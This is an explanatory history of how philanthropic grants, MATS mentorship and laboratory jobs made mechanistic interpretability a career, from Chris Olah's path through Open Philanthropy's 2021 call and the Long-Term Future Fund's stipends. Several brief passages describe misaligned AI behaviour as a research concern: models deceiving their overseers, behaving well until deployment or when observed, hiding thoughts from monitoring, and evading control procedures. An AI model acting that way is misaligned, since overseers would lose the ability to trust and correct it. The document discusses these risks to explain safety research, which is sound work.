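# How Grants and Jobs Made Mechanistic Interpretability a Career Path

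## What interpretability researchers do and what a research career requires

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Their work is part of both machine learning and AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. A handful of people worked on it around 2020, and hundreds did by 2025. They work at universities, non-profits, start-ups and the companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier laboratories (chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI).

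The field exists because nobody writes the procedures a neural network uses to solve its tasks. Developers design a training process, the process adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the finished network comes with no description of how it works. Neel Nanda, who has done interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared the job with reverse engineering on the podcast AXRP in early 2023. An engineer can recover readable source code from a compiled program, the unreadable file that a computer runs. Nanda wanted to do the same for a trained network, though he also called the question of how to define the field "annoyingly fuzzy".

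Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this work from older research into why a model made one particular decision, such as which parts of a photograph led it to the label "dog". Mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. By the paper's standard, understanding a network's mechanisms should let a researcher predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

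Interpretability is attractive for AI safety because a model's outward behaviour can mislead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that questioning a model that has learned to deceive is a bit like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would find such problems by looking inside the model.

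### A feature, a circuit and a test

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin from a similar sentence in its training text, or it may first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then find the capital of Texas. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the model's internal computation between the prompt and the answer.

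Individual neurons, the network's basic units, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so there are not enough for each concept to have its own. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that uses 30 million features instead of neurons. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that appears on few inputs and often corresponds to something a person can name. To name a feature, the researchers read the text passages that activate it. If the passages all concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

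They then traced which features raised the activity of which others on the Dallas prompt. Features for Dallas raised the activity of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" raised the activity of a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that favour the output "Austin". A set of features joined by causal links like these is called a circuit. They also found the stored shortcut, which operates alongside the two-step route.

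At this point the circuit was only a hypothesis about the substitute network. To test it on Claude itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Texas activity fell but the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model produced words that were not capitals. The most telling experiment replaced Texas with California. The researchers found the model's California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had linked Dallas directly to Austin, there would have been no middle step to replace.

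This is a success, and Lindsey and colleagues present it as one, but their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the work consists of

Most projects, large or small, follow the same three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers repeating the last two steps several times, designing new experiments for each proposal, although published papers usually show only the final version. People do much of this work by hand. In the Dallas example, they read the passages, chose the labels and grouped the features.

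Interpretability researchers often use two tools. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a few active, often nameable features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from that activity whether a chosen concept is present.

Probes and sparse autoencoders suit different situations. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined and collected examples of, while a sparse autoencoder may find features that nobody was looking for. But a sparse autoencoder can lose much of the information a model uses. In results cited by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features, and the model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A probe can succeed by detecting information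 that the network carries but never uses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes as clues that need a causal test before they amount to a mechanistic explanation. The Texas–California swap is one such test.

Interpretability also offers problems small enough for beginners. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned to add numbers in modular arithmetic, where counting wraps round as on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only after reverse-engineering the network. Such a study doesn't require a frontier model, and findings from small models sometimes hold in larger ones. Nanda told AXRP that a simple circuit first found in two-layer models had appeared in every transformer he and his colleagues had examined, up to about 13 billion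 parameters. Sharkey and colleagues caution, however, that researchers have tended to pick tasks because they are easy to study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

### The other agendas open to a newcomer

Interpretability is one alignment agenda among many. An alignment agenda is a research programme with its own theory of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A newcomer, meaning someone choosing a first research topic or first job in AI safety, could have picked one of these instead:

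- Learning from human feedback: people judge a model's outputs, and further training moves the model towards the outputs they preferred. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) files this under teaching models human-aligned objectives.
- Scalable oversight: techniques that let less capable systems, or people, supervise more capable ones, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts it. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge.
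- Dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations: tests of whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon, and of whether it tends to deceive or to pursue goals its developers did not intend.
- Agent foundations: philosophical and mathematical work on ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision theory, which a plan for aligning very capable systems might need.
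- Control: procedures for getting useful work out of an AI system, and preventing sabotage, on the assumption that the system is actively trying to get round them.

The descriptions of control and agent foundations come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which divides the field far more finely than this section does. The agendas also overlap. For example, a probe for deception is an interpretability method, but it can also serve as a monitor in a control procedure or as part of an evaluation. The overlap is greatest for pragmatic interpretability, which uses any method that measurably helps with a concrete safety task, whether or not the method examines the model's internals. It is smaller for ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a model's computation nearly completely.

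### From a topic to a career

Even an important research topic may not provide anyone with a living. It becomes a career when a person without a reputation can get from first reading about it to a secure job, and can later leave that job and keep working on the topic. This requires roughly six things, which four kinds of payer can supply.

| Stage | Philanthropy | University | Frontier laboratory | Venture capital |
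|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning materials | Grants to people who write courses | Lectures and courses | Papers and software that staff publish | Tools that a start-up releases |
| Paid first project | Stipends and personal grants | Doctoral funding | Internships | Internships, in small numbers |
| Mentor | Mentored programmes | Supervisors | Staff who take on interns or outside students | Senior staff, where a company has them |
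| Credential | Paid time in which to write a paper | Papers and a degree | Papers, where the company allows publication | Papers, where the company allows publication |
| First permanent post | Jobs at non-profits, while grants last | Professorships and research staff posts | Salaried research and engineering jobs | Salaried jobs at start-ups |
| Second employer | Seed money for new non-profits | Another department | A competing laboratory | Another start-up |

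Philanthropy has the widest reach. Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period, used *A Call for AI Safety Research* to invite proposals for anything from credits for running experiments on a company's models to seed funding for new research organisations. A funder can therefore support a beginner's first project and also help create the organisation that later hires her. But grants last a limited time, so an independent researcher, who lives on a personal grant and has no employer or university post, may have to apply again even after finishing a good paper.

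A doctoral program combines the middle stages by providing an income, a supervisor and a credential at one institution, but it takes several years. Some posts require the degree, and *AI safety technical research career review* gives professorships as an example. Outside academia, the same guide distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research and are often software engineers. A first permanent post therefore need not go to the person with the most papers.

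The mentor and the credential matter because they help employers tell applicants apart. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice and wants more people in the field, but its account is consistent with a market in which jobs stay unfilled while applicants are rejected. Creating more jobs does little for the rejected applicants if nobody funds the stages that lead to them.

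Companies are better placed to support the later part of a research career. A frontier laboratory can pay a salary for years without a grant renewal, and a venture-funded start-up can do so for as long as investors believe in its product. A laboratory may also fund start-ups. In one essay, Amodei both advertised openings on Anthropic's interpretability team and said that the company was investing in interpretability start-ups.

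For someone deciding how to spend five years, a second employer may matter as much as the first, because researchers in a specialty that only one company hires for depend on that company's budget and continued interest. Nanda had more than one place to work. By the time of the AXRP interview he had held several research internships, worked at Anthropic and gone independent, and he was about to join DeepMind. *AI safety researcher career review* profiles Catherine Olsson, who went from a doctoral programme at New York University to OpenAI, then Google Brain, then Anthropic, although her example concerns AI safety work in general. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed affiliations that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, the company Goodfire, Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv University. Researchers could move between a fair range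 of places, though a list of co-authors doesn't show how many of those places were hiring.

### Three claims about money and jobs

People who discuss the growth of interpretability often treat three claims as one: that money made the field larger, that jobs made it a career, and that jobs drew people away from other research agendas. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

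The field's growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds is consistent with the claim that grants and jobs made it larger. But interest in language models surged in the same years, and some of the newcomers would have joined anyway, as doctoral students on ordinary university funding or as amateurs working in the evenings. To show that the money contributed to this growth, one has to find people who could not have done the research without it.

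Whether interpretability became a career depends on what happened to people after their first project. The size of the field doesn't show whether it offers good careers, because funders can pay for many short stipends even when hardly anyone hires the recipients afterward. The relevant evidence is the number of permanent posts, how long people stay in them, and whether those who leave find another job in the same specialty.

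Diversion is the hardest of the three to establish because it is a claim about what particular people would otherwise have done. Someone who would have worked on agent foundations but chose interpretability because it had openings is evidence of diversion. Open Philanthropy reports that many researchers have switched into safety research in recent years, but people from outside the field, such as a physicist who would have stayed in physics, can enlarge one agenda without taking anyone from another.

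People also choose interpretability for reasons other than jobs. When asked on AXRP why he did it, Nanda first called it "just really fun" and then gave his safety reasons. Amodei recommends the field to academics and independent researchers because it feels like basic science and much of it doesn't need huge computing resources. He is recruiting, so he has good reason to make it sound attractive, but the modular-arithmetic study supports his claim about computing. A student may choose interpretability because she can start this weekend on a small model, without ever looking at job listings. A headcount would not distinguish her from a student who chose the field for the salary.

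## Before 2022: one small research group and the first dedicated grants

Before 2022, hardly anyone could make a living from mechanistic interpretability. The work developed at two companies, Google and OpenAI, and much of the surviving detail about who was paid to do it comes from the career of one researcher, Chris Olah. He began studying the insides of neural networks around 2013, founded OpenAI's interpretability team, and then left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. In 2021 he also wrote Open Philanthropy's call for grant proposals for this kind of research.

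### From Google Brain to Anthropic

In 80,000 Hours' August 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah describes how he got into research without a university degree. In 2012, after dropping out of university, he took a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for people under 20 that gave him $100,000 and two years to pursue his own projects. He thinks the money mattered less than its effect on the adults around him, who had opposed his plans until somebody backed them.

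Olah spent about a year on 3D printers. He then attended a seminar series in Toronto that Michael Nielsen ran to practise the material for a textbook he was writing on neural networks. Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah also wrote to research groups asking to visit, sometimes spending a week on one email. After he gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, took him on as an intern. The internship lasted two years and led to a full-time job.

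Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, had about 30 people at the time. Olah contributed to several projects there but mostly tried to find out what neural networks were doing internally. He remembers very few others who thought about the question. Matthew Zeiler did a little work on it and then mostly stopped. Alex Mordvintsev discovered the first results behind DeepDream, a method that repeatedly alters a picture to make chosen neurons respond more strongly, and Olah dropped his other projects to join him. The hallucinatory images became famous in 2015, but the attention did little for the research. Olah mostly recalls emails from psychologists who wanted to collaborate. Nothing in his account suggests that Google had a vacancy for an interpretability researcher. He had a general research job, and his managers let him spend his time on interpretability.

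After a few years, Olah wanted to build his own group and publish its findings as it went along. He and his managers agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for that, so he moved to OpenAI and founded what he called the Clarity team. The team worked on the "circuits agenda", an attempt to understand neural networks fully by tracing how their neurons connect. They published the results in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found for unusually clear explanations of research. The articles came out between March 2020 and April 2021, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where Anthropic's researchers later continued the series.

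These accounts don't give the team's size, but *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) lists nine authors for the whole series. That is a fair guide to the size of the group but not to the number of jobs, because a co-author may have worked elsewhere or spent only part of her time on the project. The figure also leaves out people who studied neural networks in other ways. In the companion interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that researchers were doing a lot of interpretability work on language models, often by testing whether a model represented a linguistic feature they already thought important. A doctoral student could make a living doing that, but paid positions for working out a network's algorithms from its weights were much rarer. Olah guessed that neuroscience had orders of magnitude more people than this circuit-style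 research.

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020. By the time of the interviews, Anthropic had 17 employees and no office. Jaan Tallinn, an investor with a long-standing interest in AI safety, had led its first large funding round, joined by individual backers rather than venture capital firms. Olah described the company's big bet on interpretability as unusual, but its most urgent vacancies were for two computing cluster engineers and one security specialist. For people who wanted to support interpretability research directly, he pointed to an opening for a data visualisation specialist. Anthropic's larger interpretability hiring came later, and even in April 2024 its *Circuits Updates* (2024) called the field small, though growing quickly.

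Olah's route was hard to copy. He had a paid first project, a mentor and eventually a salaried post, but he found each separately and largely through personal contact. He also needed an American visa for people of "extraordinary ability" because he had no degree. He thinks machine learning employers care more about good results than credentials, but he also says the field was easier to enter when it was smaller. He says almost everyone who writes to ask him whether to go to university should go.

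Job openings had little to do with why he chose the topic. He remained amazed that people had built systems that did things nobody knew how to program, and he saw interpretability as a bet that most other researchers weren't making. Jobs could only have drawn people into the field after this period, when those jobs existed.

### The 2021 request for proposals

In 2021 Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy ran a request for proposals, a public call in which a funder names the research it wants and invites grant applications. Open Philanthropy invited Olah to write part of the call. Around 2012 or 2013, Olah had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, later of Open Philanthropy, through their mutual friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student. Karnofsky told Olah that his 3D printing project didn't seem valuable but was a good way to develop skills. The dinner suggests how small the circle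 was, though it doesn't explain the invitation.

Beckstead and Bergal's draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), offered up to $750,000 for projects of up to two years, with applications due on 1 December 2021. It was unfinished and still contained a note to add more reasons for one of the research directions. They raised the limit to $1 million in the final version, which Open Philanthropy announced with a deadline of 10 January 2022, later extended to 17 January.

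Beckstead and Bergal thought that learning from human feedback, one possible way to control advanced AI, could fail in several ways. Some behaviour might be too complicated for people to judge, and a system might learn to deceive the people judging it. A system could also behave well throughout training and then pursue some other objective in an unfamiliar situation, either because it had learned the wrong lesson or because it had been behaving well on purpose until its developers released it. They asked for work in four directions:

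- Measuring and forecasting risks: experiments that measure these failures and show how they change as systems improve.
- Techniques for enhancing human feedback: ways for people to give good training signals on tasks that they would otherwise find too difficult or expensive to judge.
- Interpretability: work towards a mechanistic understanding of neural networks, which could uncover failures that nobody had thought to test for.
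- Truthful and honest AI: systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, while still performing well on standard tests.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* was open to anyone, whether they worked at a university, at a company or from home. Under the final rules, applicants sent a CV, a budget, a time estimate and a project description of two to five pages. The draft rules had allowed ten. The description had to cover the planned steps, what people would learn if the project went well, and how that knowledge would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Staff promised to examine the last part critically. They planned to tell applicants by late February whether they had passed the first stage, interview some of those who had, and decide by late March. Successful applicants would then report every six months.

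In the draft application form, Open Philanthropy allowed budgets to include salaries, computing, data collection and overhead (the share a university takes for its general running costs), with overhead capped at 10 per cent of a project's direct costs. It encouraged applicants to ask for more computing than a typical academic grant would cover. It also said it especially valued references from people who had worked on AI alignment, which favoured applicants who already knew someone in the field.

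The grants' short duration was the main drawback for anyone hoping to make a living from one. Each grant covered a single project and could not be renewed, although Open Philanthropy said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for a larger, longer grant.

### What Olah asked applicants to do

Each research direction was to have its own detailed document, and Olah wrote the one on interpretability. Bergal and Beckstead posted it for him on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, so he wouldn't have to answer comments.

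Olah (2021) asked for research on reverse-engineering trained networks, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had predicted. Olah argued that developers can test for the problems they expect and train them away, but to find the rest, they would have to read through the network as programmers read through code.

Olah had some evidence that this could work. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, found neurons related to race, religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal attributes. A neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Work on bias in machine learning tended to focus on race and gender, and an auditor who tested only for those would have missed several of the others. Olah and his colleagues could study CLIP partly because they worked at OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that the study would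 have been impossible without access to state-of-the-art models.

Olah proposed fully reverse-engineering any one modern network as a long-term target. Nobody had done this for a network of any complexity. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier, where they had accounted for about 30 per cent of the neurons. An applicant could also build a new network designed to be easier to understand, as long as it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train.

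He then described three kinds of project in more detail. The most approachable, which he recommended as a starter project, was to find and explain a new feature or circuit. A more ambitious kind was to make the method work on larger models. The biggest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered detected curves in images and had about 50,000 parameters, and language models were many orders of magnitude larger. Olah hoped that researchers would find patterns that let them understand many neurons at once. In the early layers of image models, for example, many neurons are rotated or resized copies of one another, and recognising this can make a circuit up to 50 times simpler. As a hypothetical example of a great success, he imagined a researcher finding that 0.1 per cent of a language model handles social reasoning, so that an auditor would know where to look for signs of deception.

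The remaining problem was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If an auditor found that a neuron for "female" excited a neuron for "nurse" and inhibited one for "doctor", she would probably conclude that the model was biased. But if the first neuron responded to wheels, women and trees, and the second to cars, nurses and waterfalls, she couldn't tell what the connection between them meant.

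Admirers of the *Distill* articles could already have imitated them, but Olah's document added a set of problems of different sizes, criteria for a useful result, and a funder prepared to pay for the work. He also directed applicants to worked examples and to notebooks of code that reproduced results from the articles. In effect, he had written down his old team's programme so that strangers could take it up. One reader who tried to reproduce some of the results commented that just finding the notebooks had taken longer than expected, and posted directions for others.

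Having the leader of the best-known group define the topic could disadvantage other approaches. Olah said he was open to them, but he expected most successful work to resemble Circuits. Researchers with a different idea of interpretability could apply, but they would have to make their case to a funder whose published description of the field came from Olah.

### Christiano's case for starting small

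Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose posts the call recommended as background reading, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He warned that he was not an expert in interpretability and that his thoughts were off the cuff, but said he was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier. He gave Olah much of the credit for championing it in that time.

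Christiano was enthusiastic about interpretability partly because it could help make AI safe. People who could follow a network's reasoning might see that it was behaving well only because it had detected that it was being observed. Even a partial understanding could settle arguments about when models become dangerous. Interpretability also kept appearing in other researchers' plans for training safe systems, which he took as a sign of its importance even though he didn't know which plans would work. But he saw a danger in using it during training. If developers penalise a model whenever it appears to have a certain kind of thought, it may just learn to hide the thought.

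Christiano was most excited by an experiment on the curve-detecting circuit. The OpenAI researchers switched off a set of neurons that seemed to detect curves, and the network's accuracy fell by 3.3 per cent. They then put in a replacement whose weights they had set by hand, based on their explanation of the circuit, and recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Christiano thought this was the right kind of test, since an explanation good enough to rebuild part of a network must have captured something the network uses. The result also surprised him, because he would have expected the neurons in existing models to be too tangled for such a replacement to work. He now suspected he had been wrong about that.

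He had several reservations about the same experiment. The sample was small, so the true effect could be quite different. Switching neurons off might do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of the loss. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest circuits to understand. Sharkey and colleagues later raised a similar concern, that researchers were choosing tasks because they were easy to study. His main reservation was that he thought the researchers could have got much cleaner results by spending longer on the experiment. For example, their replacement worked only in greyscale.

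Christiano agreed with almost everything in the call. If anything, he leaned slightly further than Olah towards detailed study of tiny parts of a network. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in proposals for scaling interpretability to larger models, but Christiano thought people should mostly not worry about scale while they were still learning to understand small pieces. He thought the main difficulty was that researchers almost never understood any part of a network well, and that there was no use in scaling a method that didn't yet work. If people learned to explain small parts properly, he expected that computers could eventually repeat the same steps on the largest models at an acceptable cost. He said he would change his mind if researchers came to understand many circuits well, but the work got no easier and nobody learned anything general from them.

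He also suggested that a newcomer "finish the job" on curve detectors and then try another neuron of similar difficulty. His main hesitation for the newcomer was that the work would be hard and other people might not appreciate it enough. That worried him less than it would have a few years earlier, because interest in alignment was growing and more people agreed that interpretability was central to it. This kind of change in reputation can make a topic safer to choose even before there are many jobs in it.

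The replies were few and mostly technical. One commenter wanted to train a model to predict the activity of some neurons from that of others, to divide a network into parts that people could study separately. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied sceptically, asking what anyone would do with the knowledge that, for example, half of a layer predicts 40 per cent of the variation in the other half. He preferred to see such techniques developed as part of a focused attempt to understand a model. Nobody argued that the whole programme was a mistake, but its harshest critics were unlikely to be reading a post about interpretability on an alignment website.

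### The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy announced its awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, an average of about $600,000 each, but no individual amounts. Six of the recipients were in interpretability: David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, and Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, both listed without an institution.

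Interpretability did not have the most recipients in this round. Seven people received grants for techniques for enhancing human feedback, seven for truthful and honest AI, two for measuring and forecasting risks, and two for work outside the four directions. A newcomer who read the list in 2022 would have had no reason to think that most grants went to interpretability, and she would have found few people like herself on it. Although anyone could apply, 20 of the 24 recipients were listed with an institution, nearly always a university.

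Academics who already held university posts didn't need a grant to begin a career. They could use the money to pay other people, however, and in Bau's case Open Philanthropy kept adding to it:

- In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models.
- In September 2023 it added $116,072 for a single postdoctoral researcher, Sam Marks, to work on mechanistic interpretability in Bau's laboratory, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023).
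- In 2024 it recommended another $1,095,017 over two years, under the title *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*.

These three awards total $1,773,217, in addition to Bau's share of the April 2022 money. Under the 2021 call, grants could not be renewed, but outstanding work could lead to larger ones, which is roughly what happened here. Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million over two years for a Harvard group led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves.

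The database entry doesn't break down the $562,128, but the award for Marks gives an idea of what it could buy. If $116,072 covered one postdoctoral researcher for a year, Bau's $281,000 a year could have supported two, with about $49,000 left for computing and everything else. Doctoral students generally cost less, so he could have hired more of them, while an experienced software engineer's salary might have used up much of the annual budget. In each case, the grant would have created only a few temporary jobs under an established supervisor, the kind a newcomer needs to write her first papers.

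Bau's two-year award would not have bought much computing. In 2021 Olah said that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its cluster, and he guessed that many academic labs had only a couple of GPUs, the chips used to train and run neural networks. Even if the cluster cost only $20 million a year, the award would have paid for about ten days of it. University researchers could still study smaller models, but examining the largest ones required more equipment than a grant to a single professor could provide. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) later gave Northeastern $9 million, 16 times the size of Bau's award, to build a shared platform on which American researchers could inspect the internal computations of large language models.

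## 2022 to 2023: stipends, courses and mentors for people without a post

The professors on Open Philanthropy's list could use their grants to hire junior researchers, but they would normally want people who already had some research to show. Graduates with no research to show needed an income while they produced some, and preferably a mentor to point out their mistakes. In 2022 and 2023, a few funders paid such people directly, often before any employer would have hired them.

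The two people who had run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call each headed one of these funders. Nick Beckstead went on to lead the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Asya Bergal, who still worked at Open Philanthropy, chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future.

### Personal grants

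Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. Applicants could be students or people changing careers, and they didn't need the backing of a university or company. The fund accepted 37 per cent of all applications, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance. Its median response time was 29 days, while applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had faced a wait of more than two months.

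One fund manager handled each application, judging the proposal and adjusting its budget. Bergal and the director of EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, then reviewed the amount. In mid-2023 the fund had four permanent managers and five guest managers. For applicants without a track record, managers often started from 70 per cent of what the person could earn for similar work in industry. For someone who could earn $120,000 a year, the starting figure for six months would be about $42,000. Managers usually approved requests close to that figure and might adjust others, though they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. They wanted to pay enough that good people could afford to leave industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people who only wanted easy money.

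These are some of the grants the fund made for interpretability and closely related work:

| Recipient | Work | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, June 2022 | Independent interpretability research and study of machine learning engineering | 7 months | $43,600 |
| Anonymous, September 2022 | Continuing a project on alignment and interpretability | 6 months | $48,000 |
| Hoagy Cunningham, October 2022 | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations | 6 months | $20,000 |
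| Joseph Bloom, February 2023 | Circuits in decision transformers, models that choose actions | 6 months | $50,000 |
| Kaarel Hänni and three others, March 2023 | Checking advanced AI systems for dishonesty | 6 months | $167,480 |
| Joshua Reiners, April 2023 | Interpretable directions in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model | 4 months | $16,300 |
| Alexander Turner, April 2023 | Interpretability, and a theory of how training shapes a model's values | 1 year | $220,000 |

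Turner's grant was about $18,300 a month, but he already had a research record and several earlier grants from the fund. Cunningham's was $3,300 a month, and the rest were between $4,000 and $8,400 a month per person. Recipients had to pay for their own health insurance and office space. Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, lists another $70,000 from the fund for Nathaniel Monson, who wanted to spend six months moving into alignment research with a focus on mechanistic interpretability.

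Some grants were much smaller. Andrei Alexandru got $11,300 for the computing costs of an interpretability challenge. An anonymous mathematician got $5,300 to spend three months learning machine learning, partly by reproducing the results of an interpretability paper.

Bloom's case shows most clearly what a personal grant could change. He had already found a circuit in a decision transformer, and Thomas Larsen, the manager who handled his application, thought the work was solid. Larsen thought that without the grant Bloom might find another funder or look for a job as a research engineer at an AI safety organisation such as Redwood Research, Conjecture or Ought, but that these jobs were so competitive he would probably not get one. If Larsen was right, the grant paid for research that no employer was likely to support, although another funder might have.

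The managers sometimes funded research directions they doubted. Oliver Habryka disagreed fairly strongly with the direction of Turner's work, but he called Turner's grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Habryka had thought the approach would be fruitless, but Turner produced more insight with it than he expected, and Habryka wanted to reward people who showed him he was wrong. Larsen also had doubts about Hänni's team. He thought their method might slightly improve monitoring but would fail if developers trained a model against it, and none of the team's four members had an established research record. Strong references helped persuade him, including one from Colin Burns, whose paper the team wanted to extend.

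Grant managers mostly judged people and proposals rather than calculating each grant's value. In an online discussion of the grants, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that managers made an explicit rough estimate of a grant's value in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. They often handled similar applications, so they didn't necessarily need a new estimate for each.

The fund was not specifically trying to build up interpretability. By a rough count, about 15 of the 275 grants it described publicly mention interpretability or one of its standard topics. Its stipends also left people free to change subject. Logan Smith got $40,000 in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, and another $40,000 that September to study how training shapes a model's values. Neither grant mentioned sparse autoencoders, which Smith later worked on with Cunningham. Their paper,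 with Cunningham as first author, described interpretable features in language models before Anthropic published similar results.

### The Future Fund's regrantors

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with much more money, and it tried a different way of finding people to support, called regranting. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explains that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund therefore gave 21 part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, budgets to spend over about six months, typically $250,000 to a few million dollars each.

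By April there were more than 100 regrantors, some with smaller budgets. The fund's staff checked their recommended grants mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments, worth about $31 million. About two thirds were below $50,000, and 60 were for work on AI. For example, David Xu received $50,000 for six months of AI safety research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months. Neither grant's description mentions interpretability, and such short descriptions make it hard to say how much the fund spent on the subject.

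A newcomer who knew a regrantor could get money within days, but the fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so contacts mattered a great deal. Supporters of keeping the list private worried that applicants would flatter regrantors or tailor proposals to their known tastes. People without contacts could apply through the fund's open call, but it lasted only three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4 per cent.

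### MATS and the search for a mentor

Newcomers with a stipend still needed someone to teach them how to do research. MATS, then called SERI MATS, paired them with established alignment researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week programme. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the fund's money that year, so it also indirectly paid for part of MATS.

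Caleb Parikh, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, recalls that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research when MATS began. Many found a mentor by sending a cold email or meeting someone at a conference, much as Olah had done ten years earlier. MATS started with seven mentors, who shared an office in Berkeley with their scholars. By mid-2023 it had 15 mentors and generally many more qualified applicants than places.

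A formal programme also saved the mentors time. Neel Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he got more emails than he could answer, and that he sent people who asked for mentorship to MATS, the main way he took on students. His stream, the group of newcomers he supervises, shows how a place on the programme worked by the 2025 application round:

1. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent Nanda a write-up with a short summary of what they had learned.
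2. He invited about 32 of them to a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs.
3. About eight went on to 12 weeks of paid research in person. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week while they wrote a paper.

The application was a small sample of the job, which helped people who could do the work but had no relevant degree or published paper. It was also demanding, since an applicant with a full-time job had to find perhaps two working days of unpaid time to complete it.

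MATS originally aimed to increase the number of alignment theorists, according to the 2022 grant. But interpretability suited a short programme, because a researcher could get results quickly on a small model and a mentor could check them. For example, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered during MATS that certain unusual strings of text make language models behave strangely. Rumbelow later applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to start an interpretability organisation. Matthew Gray, the fund manager who assessed her application, was excited about the grant mainly because of this work. He wrote that interpretability results are easy to verify and replicate. This helps newcomers whom funders don't know, since other people can run their code and check the results.

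Scholars often needed more than eight weeks to finish a project. Many continued with the same mentor in an extension phase or did independent research, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of this work. The $48,000 grant in the table went to a MATS scholar, and Hänni's team had also begun its project at MATS. Extensions were also available for other agendas. Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for three more months on agent foundations, and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 for a four-month extension in London on using language models to help with research.

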